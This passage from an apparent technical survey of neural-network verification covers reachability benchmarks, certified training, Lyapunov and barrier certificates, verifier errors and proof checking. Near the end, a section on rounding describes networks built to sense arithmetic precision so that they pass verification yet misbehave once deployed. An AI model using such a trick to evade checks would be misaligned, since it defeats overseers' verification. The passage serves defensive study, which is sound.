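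The CartPole property probably holds for the full starting set. Manzanas Lopez (2024) reports that GoTube, a tool that gives statistical guarantees, passed that case in 40 seconds with 90% confidence. GoTube also passed the quadrotor in eight seconds, far faster than any of the sound proofs, but it succeeded on docking only with half the starting radius. Its guarantee is much weaker than a proof, since 90% confidence allows a one-in-ten chance that the computed set is wrong. Still, the CartPole result suggests that the other tools failed because their bounds were too loose rather than because the controller is faulty.

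### Width of the starting set

Attitude control and the quadrotor allow a rough comparison of how the width of the starting set and the number of states affect verification. Both have controllers with three layers of 64 neurons, a control step of 0.1 seconds, and starting sets that vary in six dimensions. The attitude system has six states and the quadrotor has 12. JuliaReach proved the attitude specification in 7.2 seconds for ranges 0.01 wide, and the quadrotor specification in 9.5 seconds for ranges 0.008 wide. With starting sets of similar width, doubling the number of states and adding 20 control steps made little difference to the time. With ranges 0.8 wide, JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor specification.

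The width of the starting set accounts for more of the difficulty here than the number of states does. The comparison is imperfect, because the plants and specifications differ and the team chose coarser settings for the quadrotor.

Narrow starting sets also limit the competition's closed-loop proofs to a small region of states, much as a robustness proof for a single photograph covers only images close to it. If each of six variables could start anywhere between −1 and 1, covering that region would take 200⁶ (64 trillion) boxes as small as the one for attitude control.

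Part of the difficulty with wide sets comes from the approximations that the tools use. Most of them replace a nonlinear function with a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near one point and can be useless farther away. An example used by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, is the function 1/(1 + 25x²), whose Taylor series around zero is

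1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − 15,625x⁶ + …

The Taylor series converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2, so adding more terms makes the approximation worse outside that interval. The terms shrink quickly at x = 0.1 but grow without limit at x = 1, where the function is only 1/26. For a polynomial of degree 10 on the interval from −1 to 1, the Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the function's true range.

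The Chebyshev method fits a polynomial to the whole input interval instead of to its center. With the same degree, its enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Xie and Alanwar prove that, for functions of this kind, the Taylor method works only up to a maximum interval width, whatever the degree, while the width that the Chebyshev method can handle grows with the degree. The Taylor limit shrinks as the function gets steeper. For an ordinary sigmoid centered on zero, the interval can extend at most π on either side, and for one ten times as steep, only about 0.31.

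Switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned some results from "unknown" into proofs. The method covers discrete-time systems and makes no difference when the plant and controller use only polynomials. Extending it to continuous-time systems would require additional error bounds of a kind that already exists. The results don't show that it solves docking or CartPole, but they suggest that better approximations could raise some of the current limits on width.

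### Number of states

Dimension affects some methods much more than others. In tests by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express verified an attitude controller and a quadrotor controller, each with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. On a single thread, the network part of the calculation took 10 seconds for the six-state attitude system and 809 seconds for the 12-state quadrotor. The time for the plant part rose from 0.5 to 198 seconds.

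A network of the same size took 80 times as long to analyze with 12 state variables as with six, because the polynomials in a Taylor model grow quickly with the number of state variables. For the same two systems in 2026, JuliaReach used only linear terms in the state variables, seven for six variables and 13 for 12. That probably explains why its analysis time hardly changed between the two systems, and why it was too imprecise for the quadrotor's full starting set.

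The other tools in the 2023 comparison had more trouble with the quadrotor. Verisig 2.0 spent five hours on the first control step before failing, NNV failed after one step, and JuliaReach's bounds grew uncontrollably after 25. Wang and colleagues named the number of states, the length of a control step and the number of steps as the main obstacles to scaling. Judging by the docking, quadrotor and CartPole results, the width of the starting set is also an obstacle, though it is not on their list.

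### Number of control steps

The bounds shrink even over a long horizon if the controller's stabilizing effect outweighs the error added at each step. More steps then mainly take more computing time. CORA's CartPole result shows that 500 steps are feasible in that case.

POLAR-Express proved in about three seconds that an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill within 150 steps. The system has only two state variables, and the car starts from rest at an uncertain position within a range 0.03 wide.

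Longer control steps would mean fewer steps, but each action would stay fixed for longer while the state moves farther, so the equations of motion can distort the set more before the controller responds. TORA's ReLU controller acts once per second, so the benchmark needs only 20 steps for 20 seconds, but JuliaReach still needed its 240 boxes.

CartPole runs for 500 steps, and its goal region is very small compared with its starting set. No benchmark has 500 steps and an easier goal, or the same goal and fewer steps, so the competition can't show how much of CartPole's difficulty comes from the number of steps.

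### Size of the network

Within the tested range, larger networks take longer to analyze but don't seem to be the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues included two systems with three states and ten control steps each. One had a controller with two layers of 20 neurons, and the other had three layers of 100, or about 40 times as many parameters. POLAR-Express took 0.03 seconds on the system with the smaller network and 1.8 seconds on the other, 60 times as long.

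The TORA benchmark has controllers with 60 and 300 neurons for the same plant, but it does not isolate the effect of controller size. JuliaReach needed 66 seconds for the 300-neuron controller and less than 0.2 seconds for each 60-neuron controller. The test of the larger controller also uses a starting set with about 400 times the volume, twice as many control steps, steps twice as long, and a different specification, any of which could account for the extra time.

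The two navigation controllers are better matched, with the same size, plant, starting set and specification. They differ only in their training, yet CORA needed 412 seconds for one and 2.3 seconds for the other, a factor of 180. Neuron count is therefore a poor predictor of running time, at least for small controllers.

### Plant and specification

JuliaReach took 825 seconds on the double pendulum, more than 100 times as long as on the unicycle, even though both have four states and the unicycle has more control steps. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons. The size of the double pendulum's controller isn't stated, but the single pendulum's controller, trained by the same method, has 50.

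JuliaReach split the starting set into 72 boxes for the double pendulum and 21 for the unicycle. Most of the difference in running time came from the time spent on each box, about 11 seconds for the double pendulum and a third of a second for the unicycle. The unicycle's equations contain only a sine and a cosine, each multiplied by the speed. In the double pendulum's equations, each arm's acceleration depends on the other arm's angle and velocity through products of sines, cosines and squares, all divided by an expression that also depends on the angles. JuliaReach also needed a much stricter error tolerance for the double pendulum.

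Specifications vary just as much in how precise the bounds must be. In the two-car benchmark, the gap starts at least 26 above the safe distance, so a rough bound is enough even though the front car's starting position can vary by 20. Rough bounds also suffice for the attitude specification, because the unsafe region is a small box in six dimensions. The system avoids it as long as at least one of the six variables is outside its unsafe range at each moment.

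The single pendulum has a much smaller margin. Its angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 and must be at most 1.0 after half a second. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists an NNV proof that needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds for a system with two states and 50 neurons. CROWN-Reach took 0.63 seconds in the same edition. The unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so a bound covering the whole final time interval was too loose, and JuliaReach had to compute the position at exactly ten seconds.

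## Can systems be designed so that proofs are easier?

Most of the results so far come from verifying fixed networks. Developers can also make proofs easier in advance by training a network so that its bounds stay tight. For a control system, they can supply a certificate function, whose properties imply safety or stability for all time, so that the verifier doesn't have to follow the system step by step.

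### Training a controller on sets of states

The navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP is designed to compare training methods. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin along both axes six seconds later. A square obstacle with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2) blocks the direct path.

Sasaki and colleagues describe how the training of the two controllers differed. The standard controller came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusted its weights in response to individual states. For the other, the developers replaced each state with a set of nearby states and adjusted the weights according to the network's response to the whole set.

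| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no published result | 33 s, 225 boxes |

The speedup is about 180-fold for CORA but only sixfold for CROWN-Reach. Ladner and colleagues report that CORA's training method carries zonotopes through the network. The set-trained controller may therefore suit CORA especially well, but CROWN-Reach, which uses different methods, also needed far fewer boxes with that controller.

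CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the specification for both controllers, so the controller with the easier proof still performs the task. The comparison covers only one pair of small controllers, and the benchmark doesn't measure other qualities that set-based training might have made worse, such as how efficiently the robot drives.

### How certified training works

Certified training applies a similar idea to classifiers. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. For robustness, the relevant quantity is the worst loss over all allowed changes to an image. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, but a program can bracket it:

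loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from guaranteed bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbation of a training image that an attack finds. This makes the network harder to fool but doesn't prove that it is robust. Certified training lowers a computed upper bound on the loss over all allowed perturbations of the image. When that bound falls far enough, it proves that the network is robust on that image.

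The most successful methods compute the bounds with plain intervals, which are among the loosest available. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call this perhaps surprising. An example shows what training on intervals does to a network. For x near zero, the expression

ReLU(3x + 3) − ReLU(2x + 2) − 1

is equal to x. If x can vary by 0.01 either way, so can the result, but interval arithmetic gives a range of ±0.05 because it ignores the cancellation between the two terms. Training on interval bounds penalizes large weights that cancel each other, and favors networks for which intervals are fairly accurate. It also rules out some networks that would have classified images better.

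Newer methods therefore weaken the penalty. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the two outer losses in the inequality above. SABR computes interval bounds for only a small box inside the allowed set, placed around a point that an attack found. Both have a setting that trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

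### The cost in accuracy

For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each one, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
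| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and networks with ordinary training classify well over 90% of them correctly. At 8/255, still a small change to a photograph, the wide network classifies 57.7% correctly and can be proved robust on 34.6%.

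A better verifier would barely help that network, since certified accuracy would rise only to about 36% even if every check that timed out could be proved. For roughly another 22% of the images, the network's answer is correct but an allowed change makes it wrong, so no proof exists. At 2/255 the verifier matters more. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but a perfect verifier might raise it to as much as 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the normal network. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

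Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (5%) timed out. The competition benchmark deliberately contains a much higher proportion of hard cases, so success rates on it are a poor guide to how often a typical check on such a network succeeds. For each network, Kaulen picked four images that had taken under 100 seconds, three that had taken longer, and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of these 60 instances (63%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. It had settled 42 of the same instances in the original runs, but the competition allowed only about six minutes per instance on average. Vibecheck settled 33, and no other tool settled more than 20.

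### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the data rather than from loose bounds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states an informal theorem that, for some kinds of data, the most accurate classifier relies on many weak clues that every robust classifier has to ignore.

Suppose each image has 10,000 features, each averaging +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with random variation of about 1. Any single feature is almost useless on its own, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so its sign identifies the animal more than 99.8% of the time. However, an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06, which is tiny compared with the natural variation in any one of them, can make a typical cat look exactly like a typical dog. A robust classifier has to rely on something else, such as one strong feature that is right 90% of the time, and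 accept the lower accuracy.

No improvement in verification or training can remove this part of the loss in accuracy. Researchers don't know how large it is for real photographs. People recognize slightly altered photographs without difficulty, which suggests that robust and accurate classification is possible in principle.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tested how much of the gap comes from poor tuning. For each method and problem, they used an optimizer to try 300 settings and kept every result that no other result beat on both standard and certified accuracy. Earlier papers had usually reported one hand-picked compromise between the two.

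This helped for small changes. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved on the best earlier results by more than one percentage point on both measures. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both. At 8/255, results have improved only marginally since interval-based training began, and the oldest method is still among the best for some trade-offs between the two measures.

These gains call for caution because Kaulen and colleagues, like most of the field, tuned their main results on the same test images they used for scoring, a practice they call clearly problematic. When they tuned on separate images, the results were always worse. The comparison with earlier work may still be fair, since much of that work did the same, but the absolute figures are too high. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) also reports that certified robustness can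 vary greatly between networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training, so a gain of one or two points could partly be luck.

Longer verification runs don't help much either. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which compromises were best. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to get a few more proofs.

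Other researchers are trying distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses teachers that resist attacks but have not been proven robust, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a related approach.

A more radical design limits the network's sensitivity directly. The layers can be built so that no score changes by more than the overall size of the change to the input. If the top score then leads the next by more than twice the largest allowed input change, the answer can't change. Proving this takes one run of the network and one subtraction, however large the network is. *LipNeXt*, another 2026 paper, concerns scaling this approach to models with a billion parameters. This design also lowers accuracy, because the limit applies everywhere, including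 where a classifier would do better with a sharper boundary.

### Lyapunov functions

For a control system, a suitable certificate function can remove the time horizon from the problem altogether. A Lyapunov function gives every state x a number V(x), which works like height in a bowl with the target state x* at the bottom. If g(x) is the state one control step after x, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives these conditions:

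- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state.
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every state except x*.

In continuous time, V has to decrease along the motion, so the verifier also needs bounds on the slope of V.

Developers can usually build V so that the first condition holds automatically. The second condition covers one step from every state in a region, so it applies again after each step as long as the system stays in that region. A single check can therefore replace a proof for each time step.

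The one-variable example where interval bounds kept growing shows the difference. The next state is x + u, the controller sets u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. Take V(x) = |x| and a piece of the range from a to b, where both are positive. Interval bounds place the next state between a − b/2 and b − a/2, so V is sure to decrease if b − a/2 < a, that is, if b < 1.5a. The piece from 0.7 to 1 passes, because the next state is at most 0.65.

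Eighteen pieces on each side of zero, 36 in total, are enough to cover every state with an absolute value between 0.001 and 1. Following the system step by step took more than 3,300 pieces just to keep the interval from widening over 20 steps. The 36 pieces cover any number of steps with the same crude interval arithmetic, because the error from one step never enters the next calculation.

The pieces would have to keep shrinking near zero, so verifiers leave out a small zone around the target or allow a small tolerance there. In this example, a state within 0.001 of zero is still within 0.0015 of it after one step. The proof therefore shows that the system ends up within 0.0015 of zero and stays there, but not that it reaches zero exactly.

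### Staying inside the region

With two or more variables, V can decrease while the system leaves the region the verifier has checked. Suppose V(x, y) = x² + 4y² and the verifier has checked the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 0.9) to (1.5, 0) lowers V from 3.24 to 2.25 but ends outside the square, where V might rise again.

The solution is to restrict the guarantee to states where V is below a chosen level. In the example, every state with V below 1 lies inside the square, and the next state has a lower V, so it's inside too. The guaranteed region is an ellipse that covers 39% of the square. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) proves a general version of this argument.

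A controller can therefore work over a larger region than its certificate shows. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network holds an iron ball at a fixed height. The Lyapunov function V also decreases at some states outside every level set that fits within the verified region, and the paper concludes that the controller stabilizes more states than the theory guarantees.

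α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but it would be wasteful to demand that V decrease throughout the box. The tutorial recommends checking that each state in the box either lies above the chosen level or has a decreasing V. Its sample code also asks for V to fall by at least 10% per step. That gives a deadline as well as a destination, since 44 such steps leave less than 1% of the starting value.

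### Barrier functions

Avoiding a collision doesn't require the system to settle anywhere. A barrier function B only separates safe states from unsafe ones in a way that the system can't cross. In a standard version for discrete steps:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

B starts at or below zero, and the third condition keeps it there at every step, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

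B usually can't be a direct copy of the specification. Suppose a car is d meters from a wall and moving towards it at v meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. "The distance is positive" is the specification, but it fails the third condition. At 20 meters per second and 30 meters from the wall, the car hasn't crashed, but it will, because it needs 40 meters to stop. A function that works is

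B = v²/10 − d

which is the stopping distance minus the distance available. If the controller brakes fully whenever B reaches zero, the stopping distance and the available distance shrink at the same rate, and B doesn't rise.

School physics is enough to derive B for this car. For a more complicated plant, developers often train a network to represent B. They can use a verifier to search for states where the network violates the conditions, add those states to the training data, then retrain and check again. This process may never produce a valid function.

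### Certificates in VNN-COMP

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test these kinds of certificates. Once developers combine the controller, the plant and the certificate function into one network, the conditions become ordinary open-loop specifications, so any VNN-COMP tool can attempt to verify them.

The cersyve benchmark concerns safety in systems with two to six state variables. In each task, a function marks certain states as safe, and the verifier has to show that all of them satisfy the constraints and that the system can't leave this set. Each task comes with two versions of the function, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. Three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The even split would make sense if fine-tuning had repaired the faulty functions, but the published totals don't separate the two versions.

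SuperSimple, which doesn't split cases, found all six counterexamples but none of the proofs. Even with networks this small, one pass of bound propagation isn't enough when the specification covers the whole state space.

A function that marks no state as safe would satisfy both of these conditions, so a proof is useful only if the safe set includes the states in which people want to operate the system.

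LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark with only 275 parameters, concerns stability. Its network combines a controller, a Lyapunov function V and a model of the drone moving in a vertical plane. The training method comes from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which applies certified training to Lyapunov functions. The ring-shaped regions in the benchmark's specifications are sets of states in which V lies between two levels. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, with an average time limit of about half a minute per instance. NNV found nine of the 12 counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither tool proved that any property held.

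A counterexample here shows that the certificate is wrong, but the system may still be stable. For example, if the next state of (x, y) is (2y, x/4), both variables halve every two steps, so the system is stable. The certificate V = x² + y² fails because the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises it from 1 to 4. But V = x² + 8y² halves at every step, which proves that the system is stable.

### Dimensions and plant models

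The check still has to cover the whole region, so the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does when a tool splits a starting set. A simple grid that divides each of six independent variables into 36 pieces would have about 2.2 billion boxes. α,β-CROWN splits only where its bounds are too loose, so real cases can require far fewer. But neither competition has a certificate benchmark with more than six state variables.

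Step-by-step reachability, by contrast, follows only the states that the system can reach from the starting set, which may be a small part of the state space, but its errors can grow with the time horizon. It may therefore suit a short maneuver from a well-known starting point, while a certificate may be better for a system that has to run indefinitely from many different states.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes a verifier must check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) proposes networks with limits on how quickly their slopes can change. A verifier can then approximate a function using its value and slope at the center of a box. Halving the box's width cuts the error to a quarter, whereas with a limit on the slope alone it would only cut the error in half. The verifier therefore needs fewer boxes along each dimension, but the total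 still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A certificate also depends on the plant model, since g(x) appears in its main condition. In LSNC-ReLU the plant model is a small network that approximates the drone's equations, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations or the drone itself.

A certificate can allow for some error. If the true next state in the one-variable example can differ from the predicted one by up to 0.05, the distance from zero after a step is at most half the old distance plus 0.05. The system then settles to within 0.1 of zero instead of reaching it. But the proof assumes the 0.05 limit, so someone has to establish it by measuring the real system. If a gust of wind or a worn motor causes a larger error, the guarantee no longer holds.

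## How far can a "verified" result be trusted?

In VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results, nnenum gave 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. All three tools use methods that are sound in theory, so their errors probably come from bugs and rounding.

Declaring a false property proved is more dangerous than reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, because the user gets no warning. Anyone who runs the network on an invalid counterexample will notice the error. Ladner and colleagues' published tally combines both kinds of error. Agate, an early-stage tool, has the highest count, 955, and its developer says a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

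Most of the errors by NeuralSAT (86) and nnenum (54) were on the safeNLP sentence classifiers. The published totals don't show how many of these errors were false proofs. Some may have been counterexamples that fell just outside the allowed inputs. The 2026 rules no longer accept such counterexamples.

NeuralSAT also gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP, but the penalties reduced its score there to zero. Benchmark scores can't fall below zero, so errors after the 65th had no effect on its score, and NeuralSAT still came fourth overall. Someone who has to rely on a single proof should look at the error counts as well as the ranking. Five tools had no recorded errors, including Vibecheck, the one written with an AI coding assistant.

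### Errors that nobody can detect

A low error count is only limited evidence that a tool's results are correct, because the organizers discover a false proof only if another entrant produces a valid counterexample. An undetected false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

This rule can miss many answers that were never proved. The tally counts 204 "verified" answers from SobolBox, the entrant that relies on sampling, as correct proofs, including 115 for ACAS Xu, and records only two errors for the tool. SobolBox didn't prove any of these 204 properties, though they may all be true.

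The vision transformer benchmark has a similar problem, because its proposers removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 random starting points found a counterexample. That left almost nothing that could expose a false proof. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proved, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, 111 for Vibecheck and 70 for PyRAT, but a program that always returned "verified" would have had the same score as ACT.

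The failure of those attacks also suggests that most of the 200 properties are true, so ACT's answers may well be right. But the competition can't establish whether ACT actually proved them, and neither can ACT's results on other benchmarks. ACT had ten incorrect results on two other benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. However, a tool can be weak on one type of network and strong on another, and ACT checks its bounds against sampled runs of the network to catch its own mistakes.

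In 2023 a different verifier, Marabou, also reported 100% on the transformer benchmark. According to *SoundnessBench*, that result was unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

One valid counterexample to any of the 200 properties would show that ACT is unsound. Its developers could also test it on transformers with known counterexamples.

### Benchmarks with known answers

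SoundnessBench includes two such vision transformers among its 26 small networks, and they contain 20 of its 206 planted counterexamples. Each counterexample is a random point near the edge of the allowed input region, where the network gives the wrong label by a margin of only about 0.01. Planting these errors conflicts with making the network resist attacks elsewhere. Training on each new attack also tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones, so SoundnessBench kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds in the training data. After training, it discarded every planted counterexample that a much stronger attack could find.

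The remaining counterexamples lie in tiny regions of the input space. In one network with 25 inputs, each of which can vary by 0.5 either way, a counterexample is on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. If such a region were a cube extending that far in each direction, a random sample would hit it with probability about 10⁻⁸².

The researchers tested four verifiers, and three produced false proofs. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of ten of the 206 false properties. All ten involved average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools compute bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA, which calculated them as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

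The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them for the transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it didn't support the transformers. No tool gave a false proof for the 16 networks that used only ordinary layers and ReLUs, so the bugs were in less common features.

The shared bug also shows that agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT often both returned "verified" on the average-pooling networks, so comparing their results would often have missed the bug. SuperSimple and the closed-loop tool CROWN-Reach also use auto_LiRPA.

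VNN-COMP has its own versions of SoundnessBench. In the 2025 version, every instance had a counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any "verified" answer would probably indicate a bug. A tool could pass that test by never answering "verified". The 2026 version also includes properties that appear to be true, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to another 45 and gave its only incorrect result of the year on the remaining instance. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results.

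The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, because its designer knew which of the 100 logic puzzles had solutions before turning them into networks. SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results on it and CORA gave one. These networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so they test how well a tool handles many cases but could not have revealed the pooling bug. The organizers say they will explore using known answers to judge results in future editions.

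Planted counterexamples can't show how often a tool fails to prove a true property. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* presents a way to construct instances whose correct answers follow mathematically from the construction. This method exposed an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers.

### Rounding

Most verification theory treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round those numbers. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, so (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1.

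Rounding can make a verifier's bounds slightly too tight. A verifier can prevent this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic (the rounded arithmetic computers use) on CPUs, but they don't claim this for GPUs, which current tools rely on for much of their speed.

Even if a verifier rounds carefully and correctly bounds what a network would output in exact arithmetic, the deployed network can produce a different output, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out. The researchers built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them.

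A designer could build such a network by including a unit that computes the sum above, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸, and using its value to switch a second behavior on or off. The network would then pass verification under one kind of arithmetic and misbehave under another.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a switch like this. In a typical network, rounding changes the outputs only slightly, which matters when a property holds by an equally small margin. A switch built in deliberately matters to anyone who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust.

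Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance, which in effect changed the problem. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the allowed inputs run from 0 to 1, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 1.00005 would count as allowed, and its output breaks the claim. One tool could therefore prove the claim while another disproved it, and both would be right under the rules.

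Since 2026, an input submitted as a counterexample has to meet the specification's input constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and check the output. If the output misses the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the organizers don't use it to penalize a tool that declared the property proved. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds.

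### Proofs that a smaller program can check

A verifier that reports a violation supplies a counterexample, but one that reports a proof usually supplies nothing anyone could check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), propose that verifiers output their proofs so that a much simpler program can check them. Leading verifiers have around 20,000 lines of code or more, and the checker has about 800. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for this approach because proving a whole verifier correct is usually infeasible, whereas with checkable proofs only the checker has to be correct.

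The earlier network with two hidden neurons, A and B, shows what such a proof contains. The claim was that its output y is at most 2.5, and branch and bound proved it in three cases:

1. A is off.
2. A and B are both on.
3. A is on and B is off.

The proof file is essentially this list. It leaves out the network's weights, which the checker reads from the network's own file. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then uses an optimization solver to check whether any input in each case could violate the claim. If the verifier skipped a case or marked one as proven too early, the check fails.

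An earlier approach, used with Marabou, also records why each case is closed. With A off, the upper line for B gives

y ≤ x1/2 − x2/2 + 1

and the input limits are x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1. Adding half of each limit shows that y is at most 2. The proof stores the multipliers, here ½ and ½, so the checker only has to multiply and add. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that this also avoids division, which makes the check less sensitive to rounding. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check would fail at that case and warn the user.

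Proofs that a network satisfies a property can be very large. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* explains why no proof format is likely to fix this in general. When a property is violated, a counterexample always provides short evidence of the violation. If every true property also had a short proof, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not.

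*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that storing the proof takes a lot of memory and that a verifier has to switch off any optimization the proof format can't express. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary steps from proofs. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

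Duong and colleagues keep the overhead of writing a proof low, because the verifier only has to record cases as it closes them. They tested their checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest of which had several thousand neurons and millions of parameters, and it was significantly faster than earlier checkers.

Checking a proof could still take far longer than finding it if the checker gives up fast bound propagation on a GPU. In the β-CROWN tests described earlier, the fastest version examined about 208,000 cases per property on average and took 118 seconds. If those cases form a single tree, about 104,000 of them are end points that a checker has to confirm. At the 2.3 seconds per case that the linear programming verifier needed in the same tests, the check would take about 67 hours. This estimate is pessimistic, since a checker can work on many cases in parallel and may be able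 to close a whole branch at once.

A user also has to trust code beyond the 800 lines. The checker in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* calls Gurobi, the same large commercial solver suspected in Marabou's false proofs. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness argument assumes the solver is correct, and suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. They also ran an automated test of the checker's code, but it explored the program only to a limited depth.

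One checker for Marabou's proofs is written in Imandra, a language that allows precise arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker itself is sound. However, precise arithmetic is slower.

Duong and colleagues' checker supports only ReLU networks, so it couldn't settle the dispute over the vision transformers. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs for "verified" results, though Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

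### What the proof is about

A correct proof can still be about the wrong property. Until 2026, VNN-COMP's specification format had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and shared software for reading the files.

The closed-loop competition still describes its specifications in plain text, which leaves room for confusion. Sasaki and colleagues write that the system in the attitude control benchmark must stay out of an unsafe region for three seconds, but in the next sentence they say the aim is to show that this specification "does not hold". Three tools proved that it does hold. The wording might explain why the report contradicts itself about immrax's result.

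Units are another weak point. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe a car that has to stay on a six-meter-wide road in a changing crosswind. They used a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that the car never leaves the road if its controller satisfies a certain inequality. The inequality has to hold whenever the last two position readings are within 3.25 meters of the center (half the road's width plus the largest sensor error). They then used Marabou to check the inequality for a neural network.

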